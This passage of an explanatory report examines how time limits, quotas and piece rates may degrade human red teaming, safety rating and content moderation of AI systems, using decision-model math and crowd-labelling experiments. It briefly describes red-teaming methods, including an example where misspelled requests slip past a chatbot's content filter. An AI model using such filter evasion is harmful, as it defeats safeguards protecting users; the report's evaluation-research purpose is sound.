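# Time limits, quotas and the quality of human safety evaluation of AI

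## How people evaluate AI safety, and how their work is timed

Companies that build chatbots, image generators and other AI systems pay people to look for the harm those systems can do. Some attack a system to see whether it will produce something dangerous or abusive. Others read the system's replies and mark which ones are harmful, and how badly. Social media platforms employ content moderators to make much the same judgement about users' posts.

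Much of this work is done under throughput pressure, meaning any arrangement that pushes workers to finish more items per hour. A task may close after a few minutes, an employer may expect a certain number of items per shift, or a worker may be paid only for finished items. Such pressure could distort safety evaluation in three ways. Hurried workers might find fewer harms, or different ones. They might judge the harms they do find to be more or less severe than they would with time to think. They might also miss subtle harms more often than obvious ones, which would make a system look safest in the areas where its faults are subtle.

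### Three jobs

A red teamer tries to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can find the fault and fix it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, which used it when modelling Soviet behaviour. They find no agreement today on what an AI red-teaming exercise should include. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, divides the work into four steps: assemble a team and set its aims, write and enter attack prompts, analyse the replies, and act on the results. In Ofcom's hypothetical example, a platform wants to install a chatbot for a young audience, and the red team tries to get pornographic content out of it. The team may discover that misspelled requests get through the filter.

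*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowd workers, people who take small paid tasks through an online platform, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Each worker picked a topic, such as getting the assistant to help with a lie, and wrote a line about the plan of attack. The worker then talked with the assistant for about four turns, choosing the more harmful of two possible replies at each turn, and finally rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers here both attacked and judged, but other exercises split these roles, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 pieces of red-teaming work, 38 of them manual. When one person does both, time spent inventing attacks leaves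 less time for reading the answers.

A rater scores or labels AI outputs without having to provoke them. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into unsafe replies. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of these items. After a short chat in which one side insists that all is well, the chatbot writes, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The rater answers yes, no or unsure to whether that last reply is unsafe for any reason. Nothing in it looks dangerous, but a conscientious rater still has to consider violence, bad advice, bias and false claims. In the smaller of the two DICES collections, every rater judged 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, or 5,600 answers per person.

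A moderator decides whether content from users breaks a platform's rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid people at outside firms such as Accenture to do this by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the example of a website that poses as a popular sporting goods shop. The logo is genuine, and only the very low prices and odd web address reveal the fraud, so a moderator who checks only the logo will let the site through.

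Meta says an AI system caught that site. Human moderation is shrinking. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Meta says people will keep the most complex and consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. If so, the average case a person reviews will require more reading than it used to.

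### What happens to the judgements

Many of these judgments become training data. Ganguli and colleagues used their workers' choices between two replies to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmless a reply is. They then used its scores to steer other models, in one case by generating sixteen replies and keeping only the two scored least harmful. If a worker misreads a pair, the preference model is trained on a wrong label. A few such errors have a large effect when the dataset is small, and Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that about 1,000 carefully selected examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field.

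Developers also act on the results directly. They may retrain the model, add a filter, order more tests or hold back a release, but they can do this only for harms that someone has noticed. Ofcom gives the example of OpenAI's Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech. OpenAI limited its release after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

Finally, human judgements are the standard for testing automatic classifiers, the programs that sort content into safe and unsafe. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human annotators reviewed such a program's verdicts and relabelled as safe 11.33% of the responses it had called unsafe. The paper concludes that the program is stricter than people are. That may well be right, but annotators who skimmed past real harm would produce the same figure. Meta likewise compares its AI systems with its most experienced reviewers before it lets the systems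 make decisions. In November 2026 it said that the newest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes this statement in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, alongside employees' complaints that the systems fail to understand nuance. If the human reviewers in such a comparison had too little time, the software will look better than it is.

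### Time limits, quotas, piece rates and rankings

Employers can hurry people in several ways, and the differences matter for what goes wrong.

A time limit is the maximum time allowed for one task. When it runs out, the task closes and the worker answers based on what he or she has read so far. A quota is a number of items to finish per hour, shift or week, and the worker decides where to save time. Suppose a rater has an eight-hour shift and a quota of 200 items, an average of 144 seconds each, and 20 of the items are long and difficult. Under the quota, the rater can spend two minutes on each of the 180 easy items and still have six minutes for each hard one. A limit of 144 seconds per item rules that out, because time left over from an easy item can't be used on a hard one. But a quota also gives a rater who finds the hard items tiresome a reason to click through them in ten seconds each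 and finish early, and a time limit doesn't.

Under a piece rate, workers earn a fixed sum per finished item instead of an hourly wage. Anthropic paid most of the crowd workers in its exercise this way, with a payment for each set of five conversations. There is no time limit or quota, but slower workers earn less per hour. At 50 cents an item and two minutes per item, a rater makes $15 an hour. A rater who spends six minutes on a doubtful reply instead of two loses a dollar, even though the employer wants that care.

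A speed ranking compares workers with each other, either openly or privately among managers. Unlike the other methods, it has no fixed target, so a pace that was acceptable becomes slow when colleagues speed up. Employers can also combine these methods, for instance by setting a quota and then ranking everyone who meets it.

In red teaming, the "task" may be a whole session. Exercises last from thirty minutes to two weeks. In a 2024 survey, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that organisers sometimes limited crowd teams' time per participant and sometimes per task. A session limit works rather like a quota, since the red teamer still chooses whether to use the time on one difficult attack or many easy ones.

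### Misses, false alarms and a misleading score

A rater can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is passing a harmful item as harmless, and a false alarm, which is marking a harmless item as harmful. Employers often want a single number that covers both, and the obvious choice is accuracy, the share of all items that the rater gets right.

If 40 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a rater who catches 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 harmless ones makes 944 correct decisions, for an accuracy of 94.4%. A rater who flags nothing, perhaps without reading anything, misses all 40 harmful outputs but is right about the 960 harmless ones and scores 96%. An employer who sets the target at 95% would warn the first rater and keep the second.

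Two further terms help explain how a score can rise while the work gets worse. Sensitivity is how well a rater can tell harmful items from harmless ones, regardless of any leaning toward one answer. The decision threshold is how much evidence of harm the rater requires before marking an item harmful. Tired or hurried raters could lose sensitivity because they take in less of what they read. They could also shift their threshold, which produces different errors. Suppose the first rater keeps the same sensitivity but raises the threshold. In the usual textbook model, where harmless and harmful items form two overlapping bell curves of apparent harmfulness, that rater might now catch 23 harms and raise only 10 false alarms.

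| Rater | Harms caught (of 40) | Harms missed | False alarms (of 960) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 32 | 8 | 48 | 94.4% |
| Same sensitivity, stricter threshold | 23 | 17 | 10 | 97.3% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 40 | 0 | 96.0% |

When few conversations are harmful, the rater who catches the most harm can come last on accuracy, because a rater who flags nothing is still right most of the time. Aroyo and colleagues drew their 350 conversations evenly from those labelled safe and those labelled unsafe, so a rater who flagged nothing would score only around 50%. They also checked for such raters and removed 19 of 123 for poor work, including some who had finished suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label.

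Researchers cannot count the harms that red teamers miss. A red teamer can miss a harm by failing to recognise it in a reply, or by never trying the attack that would have produced it. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", so there is no total to compare with the number of harms found.

### Severe harms and subtle ones

A severity rating scores how harmful an output is. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had annotators use five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Level three means noticeable harm that a person can manage with some effort, and level four means significant harm with long-lasting consequences. To choose between them, an annotator has to imagine what happens after someone follows the advice, and has to do so repeatedly. In the study's second phase, 12 people supplied 34,848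 ratings, an average of 2,904 each. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reduces the guesswork with worked examples, though for an AI judge rather than a human. On its scale from 0 to 5, "stop your insulin" is an example of a 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is an example of a 1.

A harm's subtlety is separate from its severity. A subtle harm is one that a person can recognise only by reading closely, checking facts, knowing the context or following a long conversation. A slur is obvious however severe it is, while a fluent, friendly answer that gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine is subtle and could kill someone. Little is lost if hurrying mainly makes evaluators miss obvious, mild harms, but it would be worrying if it made them miss subtle, severe ones like the wrong dose.

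### No agreed answer key

All of these error counts depend on knowing which 40 outputs are harmful, but competent people often disagree about that.

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, and found low agreement on how well each attack had succeeded. On the five-point scale, the reviewers and the original attacker had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49. Some of that gain is automatic, because a 3 and a 4 no longer count as a disagreement, but it suggests that people disagree more about how well an attack succeeded than about whether it succeeded at all.

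Expert evaluators also disagree. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health, with shared instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 0.40 is the usual minimum, and it was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreement to different clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist prioritized safety, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third cultural context. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession, but their ratings show that careful experts can disagree for reasons that more care would not remove. Averaging their scores may produce a position that none of them holds.

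The effect of haste on ratings is hard to isolate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: raters may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the policy may be ambiguous, or raters may hold different values. A policy is ambiguous if, for example, it bans offensive language without saying whether a teacher may quote some. Errors from haste mostly belong to the first category, but all three look the same in a spreadsheet of yes and no answers. The normal remedy is aggregation, combining several people's judgements of one item, usually by majority vote or average. Aroyo and colleagues put the typical number of raters at three to five. A vote among so few can cancel one person's slip, but it can't correct an error that all of them made by skipping the same paragraph. If only one rater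 read carefully, the others can outvote that rater, whose answer then looks like the mistake.

Researchers can separate the effect of time from differences in raters' values in two ways. They can randomly give people more or less time to rate the same items, so that differences in values even out between the groups and any remaining gap comes from the time. Or they can use seeded items, which have a known answer and are mixed unannounced into the ordinary work. Seeded items are cheap and employers can use them every day, but the easiest items to agree on in advance are the clear ones, so a rater can do well on them and still miss most of the subtle harm.

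## Theory: why less time changes judgements, and why quotas change effort

Throughput pressure can damage a safety judgement in two ways. A rater may run out of time before taking in what an item contains, or may have enough time but lose money by using it. A longer time limit would help only with the first problem. Psychologists have studied the effects of time shortage, and economists have studied the effects of pay. Their theories were not developed for AI evaluation, but they give fairly exact predictions about which errors to expect.

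### How a hurried decision goes wrong

Decisions tend to become less accurate as people spend less time on them, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of this effect in choices to 1911, when Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by response time and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy.

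The usual explanation grew out of statistical work on problems such as factory inspection. An inspector can check whether a batch has too many defects by testing units one at a time, but each test takes time and effort. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out an efficient procedure in which the inspector keeps a running total of the evidence and stops as soon as it favours one answer strongly enough.

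*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. For a rater, the answers might be "harmful" and "harmless". As the rater looks at a reply, each moment adds a little evidence for one or the other. The evidence is noisy. In a reply about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, the word "kill" may briefly count toward "harmful". The total therefore wanders, but on average it moves toward the right answer at a steady speed, called the drift rate, which is higher when the evidence is clearer. The rater answers when the total reaches a boundary, and makes an error when noise carries it to the wrong boundary first.

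A person in a hurry moves the boundaries closer together. The total reaches one of them sooner, but a shorter run of misleading evidence is enough to produce the wrong answer. Ratcliff and McKoon tested this with people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They needed to change only the distance between the boundaries to explain the effect of telling people to be fast rather than accurate, and only the drift rate to explain the difference between easy and hard displays. Heitz reports that other researchers doubt that hurry changes only the boundaries, and think it may also alter how strongly the brain responds to what it sees.

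Heitz, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, cautions against comparing groups of people at a single speed, because a low score may reflect a harder task or less caution. If one annotation team finds fewer harms than another, its members may be less able or may be working faster.

### Obvious and subtle harms under a time limit

When a time limit cuts the decision short, the rater gives whichever answer is ahead. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), derive the chance of an error in this case. Subtracting it from one gives the chance of a correct answer:

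accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

Here v is the drift rate, T is the time allowed and s is the strength of the noise. Φ, the Greek letter phi, turns a number into a probability, which is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below that number. So Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

The square root comes from the way noise builds up. After time T, the total has moved an average of vT toward the right answer. Noise gives it a standard deviation of s√T, which grows more slowly than T because random ups and downs partly cancel. Dividing vT by s√T gives v√T/s, the number of standard deviations between the average total and the point where the rater would be undecided.

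For illustration, let s be 1, with a drift rate of 1 for an obvious harm and 0.3 for a subtle one. The units of time are arbitrary, so a T of 4 need not mean four seconds.

| Time allowed (T) | Accuracy on the obvious harm (v = 1) | Accuracy on the subtle harm (v = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 100% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 61.8% |

Cutting the time from 16 to 4 lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on the obvious harm and 16 on the subtle one. An employer who tested the shorter limit on obvious harms would notice almost no change. Cutting it again, from 4 to 1, lowers accuracy by 14 points on the obvious harm and 11 on the subtle one, where accuracy is by now not far above chance and has less room to fall. A moderate cut therefore mainly affects judgements of subtle harms, while a severe cut affects both. To reach the 97.7% accuracy that evaluators achieve on the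 obvious harm at a T of 4, they need a T of about 44 on the subtle one, about 11 times as long.

A quota lets the rater decide when to stop, a case Bogacz and colleagues also cover. If each boundary lies a distance z from a neutral starting point, the chance of an error is 1/(1 + e^(2vz/s²)). Reducing z from 4 to 2 leaves accuracy on the obvious harm almost unchanged, at 98.2%, but lowers accuracy on the subtle harm from 91.7% to 76.9%. The average time spent falls from 4.0 units to 1.9 on the obvious harm and from 11.1 to 3.6 on the subtle one. A rater short of time therefore saves the most per item by being less careful with subtle harms.

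Laboratory results fit this picture loosely. *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* reports an experiment that split 400 people into eleven groups with different deadlines, most of them between 0.2 and 2.5 seconds. Accuracy rose with the deadline, by an amount that depended on how many dots moved together, which sets the difficulty. The formula implies that the gain depends on difficulty in some way, but it also implies, more specifically, that hard items suffer first. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, people matched faces with a target of one, two or four seconds. Accuracy was worst at one second, a pace that 6 of 20 people failed to keep up. Participants rarely ran over the longer targets. A limit longer than people would take anyway does not really reduce their time, so judging a limit's effect requires knowing how long people take without one.

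Some hurried people may decide properly on some items and answer the others at random, as in the fast-guess model, an older rival theory that Heitz describes. If a rater with the long limit of 16 guessed on a fifth of the items, accuracy would fall from about 100% to 90% on obvious harms and from 88.5% to 80.8% on subtle ones, a slightly larger drop for the obvious harms. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still rose with time in a 1973 experiment by Reed that ruled out fast guesses by letting people answer only when a signal came. But Reed's participants had no quota to fill, and a rater with a quota has more reason to guess.

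### Reading, looking things up and thinking in steps

Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-step decisions that take less than about a second and a half on average. They give reasoning tasks as an example of a poor fit. Most safety judgements take longer and involve reading, looking things up and reasoning in steps. The model also allows only two answers, so it doesn't cover severity ratings or the search for new attacks in red teaming.

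When raters have to read a long reply, their accuracy can jump at a certain point instead of rising smoothly with time. Suppose a reply runs to 480 words, the rater reads 240 words a minute, and only the last sentence is harmful. After 110 seconds the rater has seen no evidence of harm, and after 130 seconds has seen all of it, so accuracy would jump at around two minutes. Fact checks work in much the same way. If it takes 90 seconds to find the safe dose of a medicine, a rater who stops after 60 seconds still can't check the dose in the reply.

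Extra time can also fail to help, or even make a judgement worse. In the basic model, the evidence for every item favours the right answer on average. But a reply that recommends ten times the safe dose can look fine, and rereading it only reassures the rater further. Bogacz and colleagues describe an extended model in which the drift rate varies from one item to the next. Suppose that subtle harms have an average drift rate of 0.3, as before, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 16% of them then have a negative drift rate, so a longer look makes the rater surer of the wrong answer. Accuracy on subtle harms can never exceed 84%, however long the limit, and cutting the limit from 16 to 4 lowers accuracy by 8 points instead of 16. To catch an error like the wrong dose, the rater would have to look up the dose instead of rereading the reply.

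So the percentages in the table don't reliably predict how real raters would perform. The ranking of harms by how much detection suffers with less time is probably more reliable, because reading to the end and checking facts also take time, and raters need to do both mostly for subtle harms.

### Misses, false alarms or both

The calculations so far concern sensitivity, but hurrying might also move the decision threshold. Many psychologists also call the model's two boundaries "thresholds", but moving those inward has a different effect. It makes a rater less careful about either answer, whereas lowering the decision threshold makes a rater more willing to answer "harmful" rather than "harmless".

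Ratcliff and McKoon allow for this kind of bias in two ways. The running total may start nearer to one boundary, as it would for a rater who expects the text to be harmful before reading it. Or the rater may change what counts as evidence for each answer, so that a mildly odd phrase that used to count slightly toward "harmless" now counts slightly toward "harmful". They treat this second change as the exact counterpart of moving the decision threshold in the older theory of overlapping bell curves.

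Raters can over-flag even without leaning towards either answer. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and all 1,000 are as hard to judge as the subtle harm above. With a T of 16, a rater catches about 35 of the harms and wrongly flags 110 harmless outputs. With a T of 4, the rater catches 29 harms and wrongly flags 263 harmless outputs. Hurrying adds far more false alarms (153) than misses (6) because there are so many more harmless outputs to misjudge.

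A slight leaning also matters more when a rater hurries. Suppose a rater starts each item half a unit toward "harmful". With boundaries two units from the midpoint, this rater wrongly flags about 5% of clearly harmless items, those with a drift rate of 1 toward "harmless". If the boundaries move in to one unit and the starting point stays the same, the rate rises to 36%, compared with a rise from 2% to 12% for a neutral rater. The first rater's miss rate for obvious harms rises only from 0.6% to 3%. For a rater who starts half a unit toward "harmless", the two error rates are reversed, so this rater misses 36% of obvious harms when the boundaries are at one unit.

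Whether raters lean towards flagging or passing doubtful items probably depends on the consequences they face for each choice. If an employer punishes misses and ignores false alarms, a rater with no time to check is safer flagging anything doubtful. If every flag requires a written explanation, passing doubtful items is quicker.

Two experiments with news headlines differ on whether time pressure changes people's bias toward one answer. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 people judge whether headlines were true or false. About half had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no limit. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. People with the limit were worse at telling true from false, but both groups leaned toward "false" to about the same degree. Under time pressure,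 people therefore more often called true headlines false and false headlines true. The limit was mild, since the median answer in an untimed pilot took 6.9 seconds.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, used AI to insert false claims into some headlines, then sent headlines to 110 people's phones for two weeks. On randomly chosen occasions, people had seven seconds to read the headline but could take as long as they liked to judge it. With the limit, they rated false headlines as more believable, while their ratings of true ones hardly changed, so the gap between the two ratings shrank by about a quarter.

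If we treat a false headline as equivalent to a harmful reply, Sultan and colleagues found more misses and more false alarms, while Shevchenko and colleagues' results seem to show only more misses. The difference may come from what the researchers limited. Someone with too little time to read can overlook a false detail, but is unlikely to imagine one that isn't there. This would be a concern for safety evaluation, because replies are much longer than headlines.

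### When careful work doesn't pay

A rater who tries to get every answer right can still fail for lack of time, but pay can change what the rater tries to do. Heitz describes a scheme in which the psychologist Paul Fitts scored people's answers with points. When Fitts wanted speed, a correct but slow answer lost half a point and a wrong but fast one lost a tenth. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. People sped up or slowed down accordingly, even without instructions.

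Paying only for correct answers doesn't guarantee care either. Bogacz and colleagues prove that there is always a placement of the boundaries that gives the most correct answers per unit of time, but this placement can allow a surprising number of errors. Suppose that clicking an answer and loading the next item take two units of time on top of the decision, and that wrong answers carry no penalty. On a batch of items as easy as the obvious harm, a rater earns most by settling for about 79% accuracy. On a batch as hard as the subtle harm, the figure falls to about 54%, because the rater would earn more by moving on to the next item than by spending longer on the current one. A piece rate usually pays for wrong answers too, in which case a rater earns most by clicking at once.

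Employers can check some parts of a job more easily than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job and not another. They begin with the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, paying factory workers by the piece can raise output and lower quality if the employer can count the pieces but can't easily judge how good they are.

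In their model, a worker divides attention among several activities. For a rater, these might be finishing items, which the employer counts, and reading them carefully, which the employer mostly can't see. How tired the worker gets depends only on the total attention spent, so the worker puts each extra bit of attention wherever it earns the most. If a careful answer pays no more than a careless one, even a small piece rate leads the rater in the model to put all their attention into finishing items.

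Holmstrom and Milgrom then suppose that the unmeasured activity is essential, so that the job is worthless without it. They prove that the best contract of the type they study pays a fixed wage, with no reward for measured output. The proof relies on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because they don't find it unpleasant up to that point. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer one activity to another and will divide the work as the employer asks, while a piece rate gives the worker a reason to favour the measured activity instead.

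That assumption favours hourly pay, since hourly raters can be bored or careless too. Under the theory, piece rates are not always a bad choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use them often monitor quality closely, and where an employer can measure quality well, the objection mostly disappears. Paying for volume can even improve quality if the two activities help each other. For example, raters who get through many items may become better at recognising harm.

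They also recommend putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A safety team could pay by the item for obvious material and by the hour for the rest, but someone would first have to separate the subtle harms from the harmless items, which is most of the work of evaluation.

Quotas can change effort even when the pay is hourly, because a rater who falls short may lose the job. Suppose careful reading takes 60 seconds an item and skimming takes 20. In an eight-hour shift, a careful rater finishes 480 items. A quota of 400 leaves time to read every item carefully, but to meet a quota of 600 even a conscientious rater has to skim at least 180. The sensible choice is to skim items that look harmless at a glance, but these include items with subtle harms. Still, a quota of 600 gives no reward for further items, so a rater who is safely ahead can slow down.

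Under a piece rate, a rater who works faster always earns more, before any penalties for mistakes. At 10 cents an item, a rater who skims each item for 20 seconds finishes 180 an hour and earns $18, while one who reads each for 60 seconds finishes 60 and earns $6. Suppose that skimming leads to mistakes on 10% of items and careful reading to none, and that the employer audits 2% of the work. An hour of skimming then produces 18 mistakes, of which the audit finds 0.36 on average, or about one every three hours. Skimming earns an extra $12 an hour, so the rater comes out ahead unless the penalty for each detected mistake is more than about $33 ($12 divided by 0.36), which is the pay for 333 items.

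Audits deter skimming less well when harms are rare and subtle. If skimming causes mistakes only on the 1% of items that contain such a harm, the audit finds a mistake about every 28 hours, and the penalty would have to exceed $333 to deter skimming. Even these figures assume that the auditors read carefully.

A $33 fine for a ten-cent task is hard to imagine, but losing the work could easily cost a rater more than that. The threat of dismissal might therefore be enough of a deterrent. However, the employer has to be sure that the audit found a real mistake. Even experts often disagree about that, so a strict employer may dismiss careful raters who merely see an item differently from the auditor.

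### Predictions

These theories could turn out to be wrong about safety evaluation, and several of their predictions are specific enough to check.

- A moderate cut in time should lower accuracy on subtle harms well before it shows on obvious ones. If obvious harms suffer just as much, raters are probably guessing on some items.
- A limit longer than people would take anyway should make little difference. Where recognising a harm requires a fact check, accuracy should drop suddenly once the limit is too short for the check.
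- If hurry only reduces sensitivity, misses and false alarms should increase together. If one increases and the other doesn't, raters have probably changed their leaning as well, toward whichever error costs them less.
- A piece rate should shorten the time raters spend on each item even when there is no timer, and a more generous time limit should do little to lengthen it.
- Raters should stay careful longest on the kinds of item that employers audit. They could then do well on seeded items and badly on the rest of the work, with the widest gap on subtle harms.

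## Experiments that put a time limit on labelling

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on crowd workers who label pictures, tweets and documents, usually so that companies can train software on the labels. Labelling resembles safety rating in that strangers make thousands of small judgements for low pay and an employer combines their answers. But most labelling tasks take only seconds and have answers that people rarely dispute, such as whether a picture shows a dog. The results are therefore a better guide to how people rate obvious harms than subtle ones.

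### How much time simple tasks need

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2025), Lim, Larson and colleagues credit Justin Cheng and colleagues with an early use of time limits in crowd work. To find out how long people need to do a task well, Cheng's team gave workers ten common kinds of task in 2015, such as choosing a category for a picture, finding a spelling mistake or searching online for the answer to a question. Each task had one of seven time limits or none. When the time ran out, the form stopped accepting input, so an unfinished answer counted as an error. For each kind of task, the team drew an error-time curve, which plots the share of wrong answers against the time limit.

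Error rates fall steeply as the time limit gets longer, then level off. In one example, workers had a 95% chance of failing with a limit of one second and a 10% chance with about two and a half seconds. Part of that drop only means that people had time to finish. Still, workers could do well at finding a spelling mistake in half the time they normally took. They took 10.9 seconds without a limit, and a limit of 5.5 seconds was enough to bring errors down to about 10%.

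In another test, the team hid the material when the time ran out but let people take as long as they liked to answer. In the online search task, workers needed to see the question for only half a second, about 3% of the time they needed to find the answer. So a time limit on the whole task would mostly reduce the time raters have to check a reply's facts, which a limit on how long they can see the reply would not do.

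Cheng's team also tried tasks with no right answer. Some workers chose which of five actions a picture showed, and others chose which of five emotions best matched their impression of it. The team compared each hurried answer with the one the same person later gave without a time limit. To give the same answer about 90% of the time, people needed roughly 2.4 seconds for the action and 4.2 seconds for the emotion. Judging how serious a harm is may be more like choosing the emotion than choosing the action.

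### Misses at high speed

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues showed workers a stream of pictures, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, say, a dog. People take about 0.4 seconds to react, so several more pictures went by before a worker pressed the key. Software therefore credited each key press to the pictures shown about 0.4 seconds earlier. It then combined the results from several workers, who had each seen the pictures in a different random order, and labelled the most consistently credited pictures as dogs.

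The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged items that were what the workers were looking for, and recall, the share of all such items that the workers flagged. False alarms lower precision. In safety work, low recall would mean that workers missed many unsafe items.

Across the picture tasks, five hurried workers matched the 97% precision of three unhurried ones in a tenth of the working time, but their recall was 81%, compared with 96% for the unhurried workers. The researchers ran similar tests with text, using two hurried workers for the articles and five for the other text tasks.

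| What workers looked for | Seconds per item, unhurried | Seconds per item, hurried | Recall, unhurried | Recall, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1.5 | 0.1 | 99% | 94% |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 | 0.1 | 99% | 83% |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 | 0.1 | 89% | 74% |
| A positive tweet | 4.25 | 0.25 | 97% | 84% |
| A word with a similar meaning | 6.23 | 0.6 | 94% | 86% |
| An article on a given topic | 14.33 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

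Recall fell by 5 percentage points for dogs and by 15 or 16 for the two harder scenes, which fits the prediction that a shorter limit reduces performance more on difficult items. Precision held up partly because the researchers set the speed for each task by accelerating the stream until precision began to fall. They accepted some loss of recall because they wanted to build large collections of correctly labelled items, and a missed dog is easy to replace with another dog. A safety team cannot make up for missing one harm by finding a different one.

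The method worked badly when Krishna and colleagues reversed the question. Workers asked to press the key when a picture did *not* contain a dog caught only 31% of those pictures. The researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per picture to raise this to 90%. People can notice a dog at a glance, but they have to scan the whole picture to rule one out. A rater who passes an AI reply as safe is also ruling something out, and so has to read the whole reply.

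Lim and colleagues used slower speeds and a harder task. They trained 30 people to recognise ten similar-looking dog breeds, then showed each person 250 photographs. One group saw each photograph for a tenth of a second, another for one second and a third for 2.5 seconds, and everyone then had as long as they liked to answer. After the researchers merged two terrier breeds that people kept confusing, accuracy was 88.3%, 97.8% and 96.0% respectively. The drop at 2.5 seconds may be due to boredom, since people had to wait for the photograph to disappear before answering, and four complained about the slow pace. With ten people in each group, it could also be chance.

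In the conference version of the paper, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2026) write that performance "diminishes only slightly" as viewing time falls. This understates the loss, because errors were about five times as common at a tenth of a second as at one second. Accuracy fell more on 16 photographs in which the dog appeared small, from 95.0% at one second to 68.8% at a tenth of a second. A rater looking for one bad sentence in a long reply similarly has to find a small target.

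### When care is worth the time

The theory also allows for items so hard that extra time barely helps. Chang, Yang and Igarashi tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (2022). They used handwritten digits, which are easy, small pictures of clothing, which are moderately confusing, and handwritten Japanese characters that even Japanese readers find very hard. Each of 24 Japanese participants labelled 100 images of each kind. Half worked quickly, with a five-second timer that displayed a warning but didn't stop them from answering. The other half had no timer, and the researchers urged them to take their time.

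| Images | Seconds per image, quick | Seconds per image, careful | Accuracy, quick | Accuracy, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.6 | 2.8 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Clothing | 3.1 | 4.2 | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Japanese characters | 3.4 | 6.1 | 58.1% | 60.1% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that care improves labels only at medium difficulty. This makes sense, since someone who can't read a character won't learn to by looking more carefully, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 12 people in each group and the reported spread of scores, the true benefit of care could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 9 percentage points for clothing, and from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8 for the characters. These ranges overlap so much that care may help as much with the hard images as with the medium ones.

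The careful group also earned 50% more, so higher pay or stricter instructions may account for some of the difference. Three simple image classifiers were 2 to 5 points more accurate when the researchers trained them on the careful group's clothing labels. If the same holds for safety labels, a model trained on hurried ratings would learn some of the raters' errors.

Careful workers also improved with practice. Their accuracy on clothing rose from 73.7% in the first half of the task to 80.0% in the second, even though they sped up. The quick group's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.0%. Perhaps people need some extra time to learn from the items they see, though the researchers don't test that explanation.

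### When a limit seemed to help

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) report in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that limiting people's time improved their judgements. Crowd workers in the United States and India read documents and rated how relevant each was to a search topic, such as eye damage from ultraviolet light. The researchers used kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how closely these ratings matched existing reference ratings.

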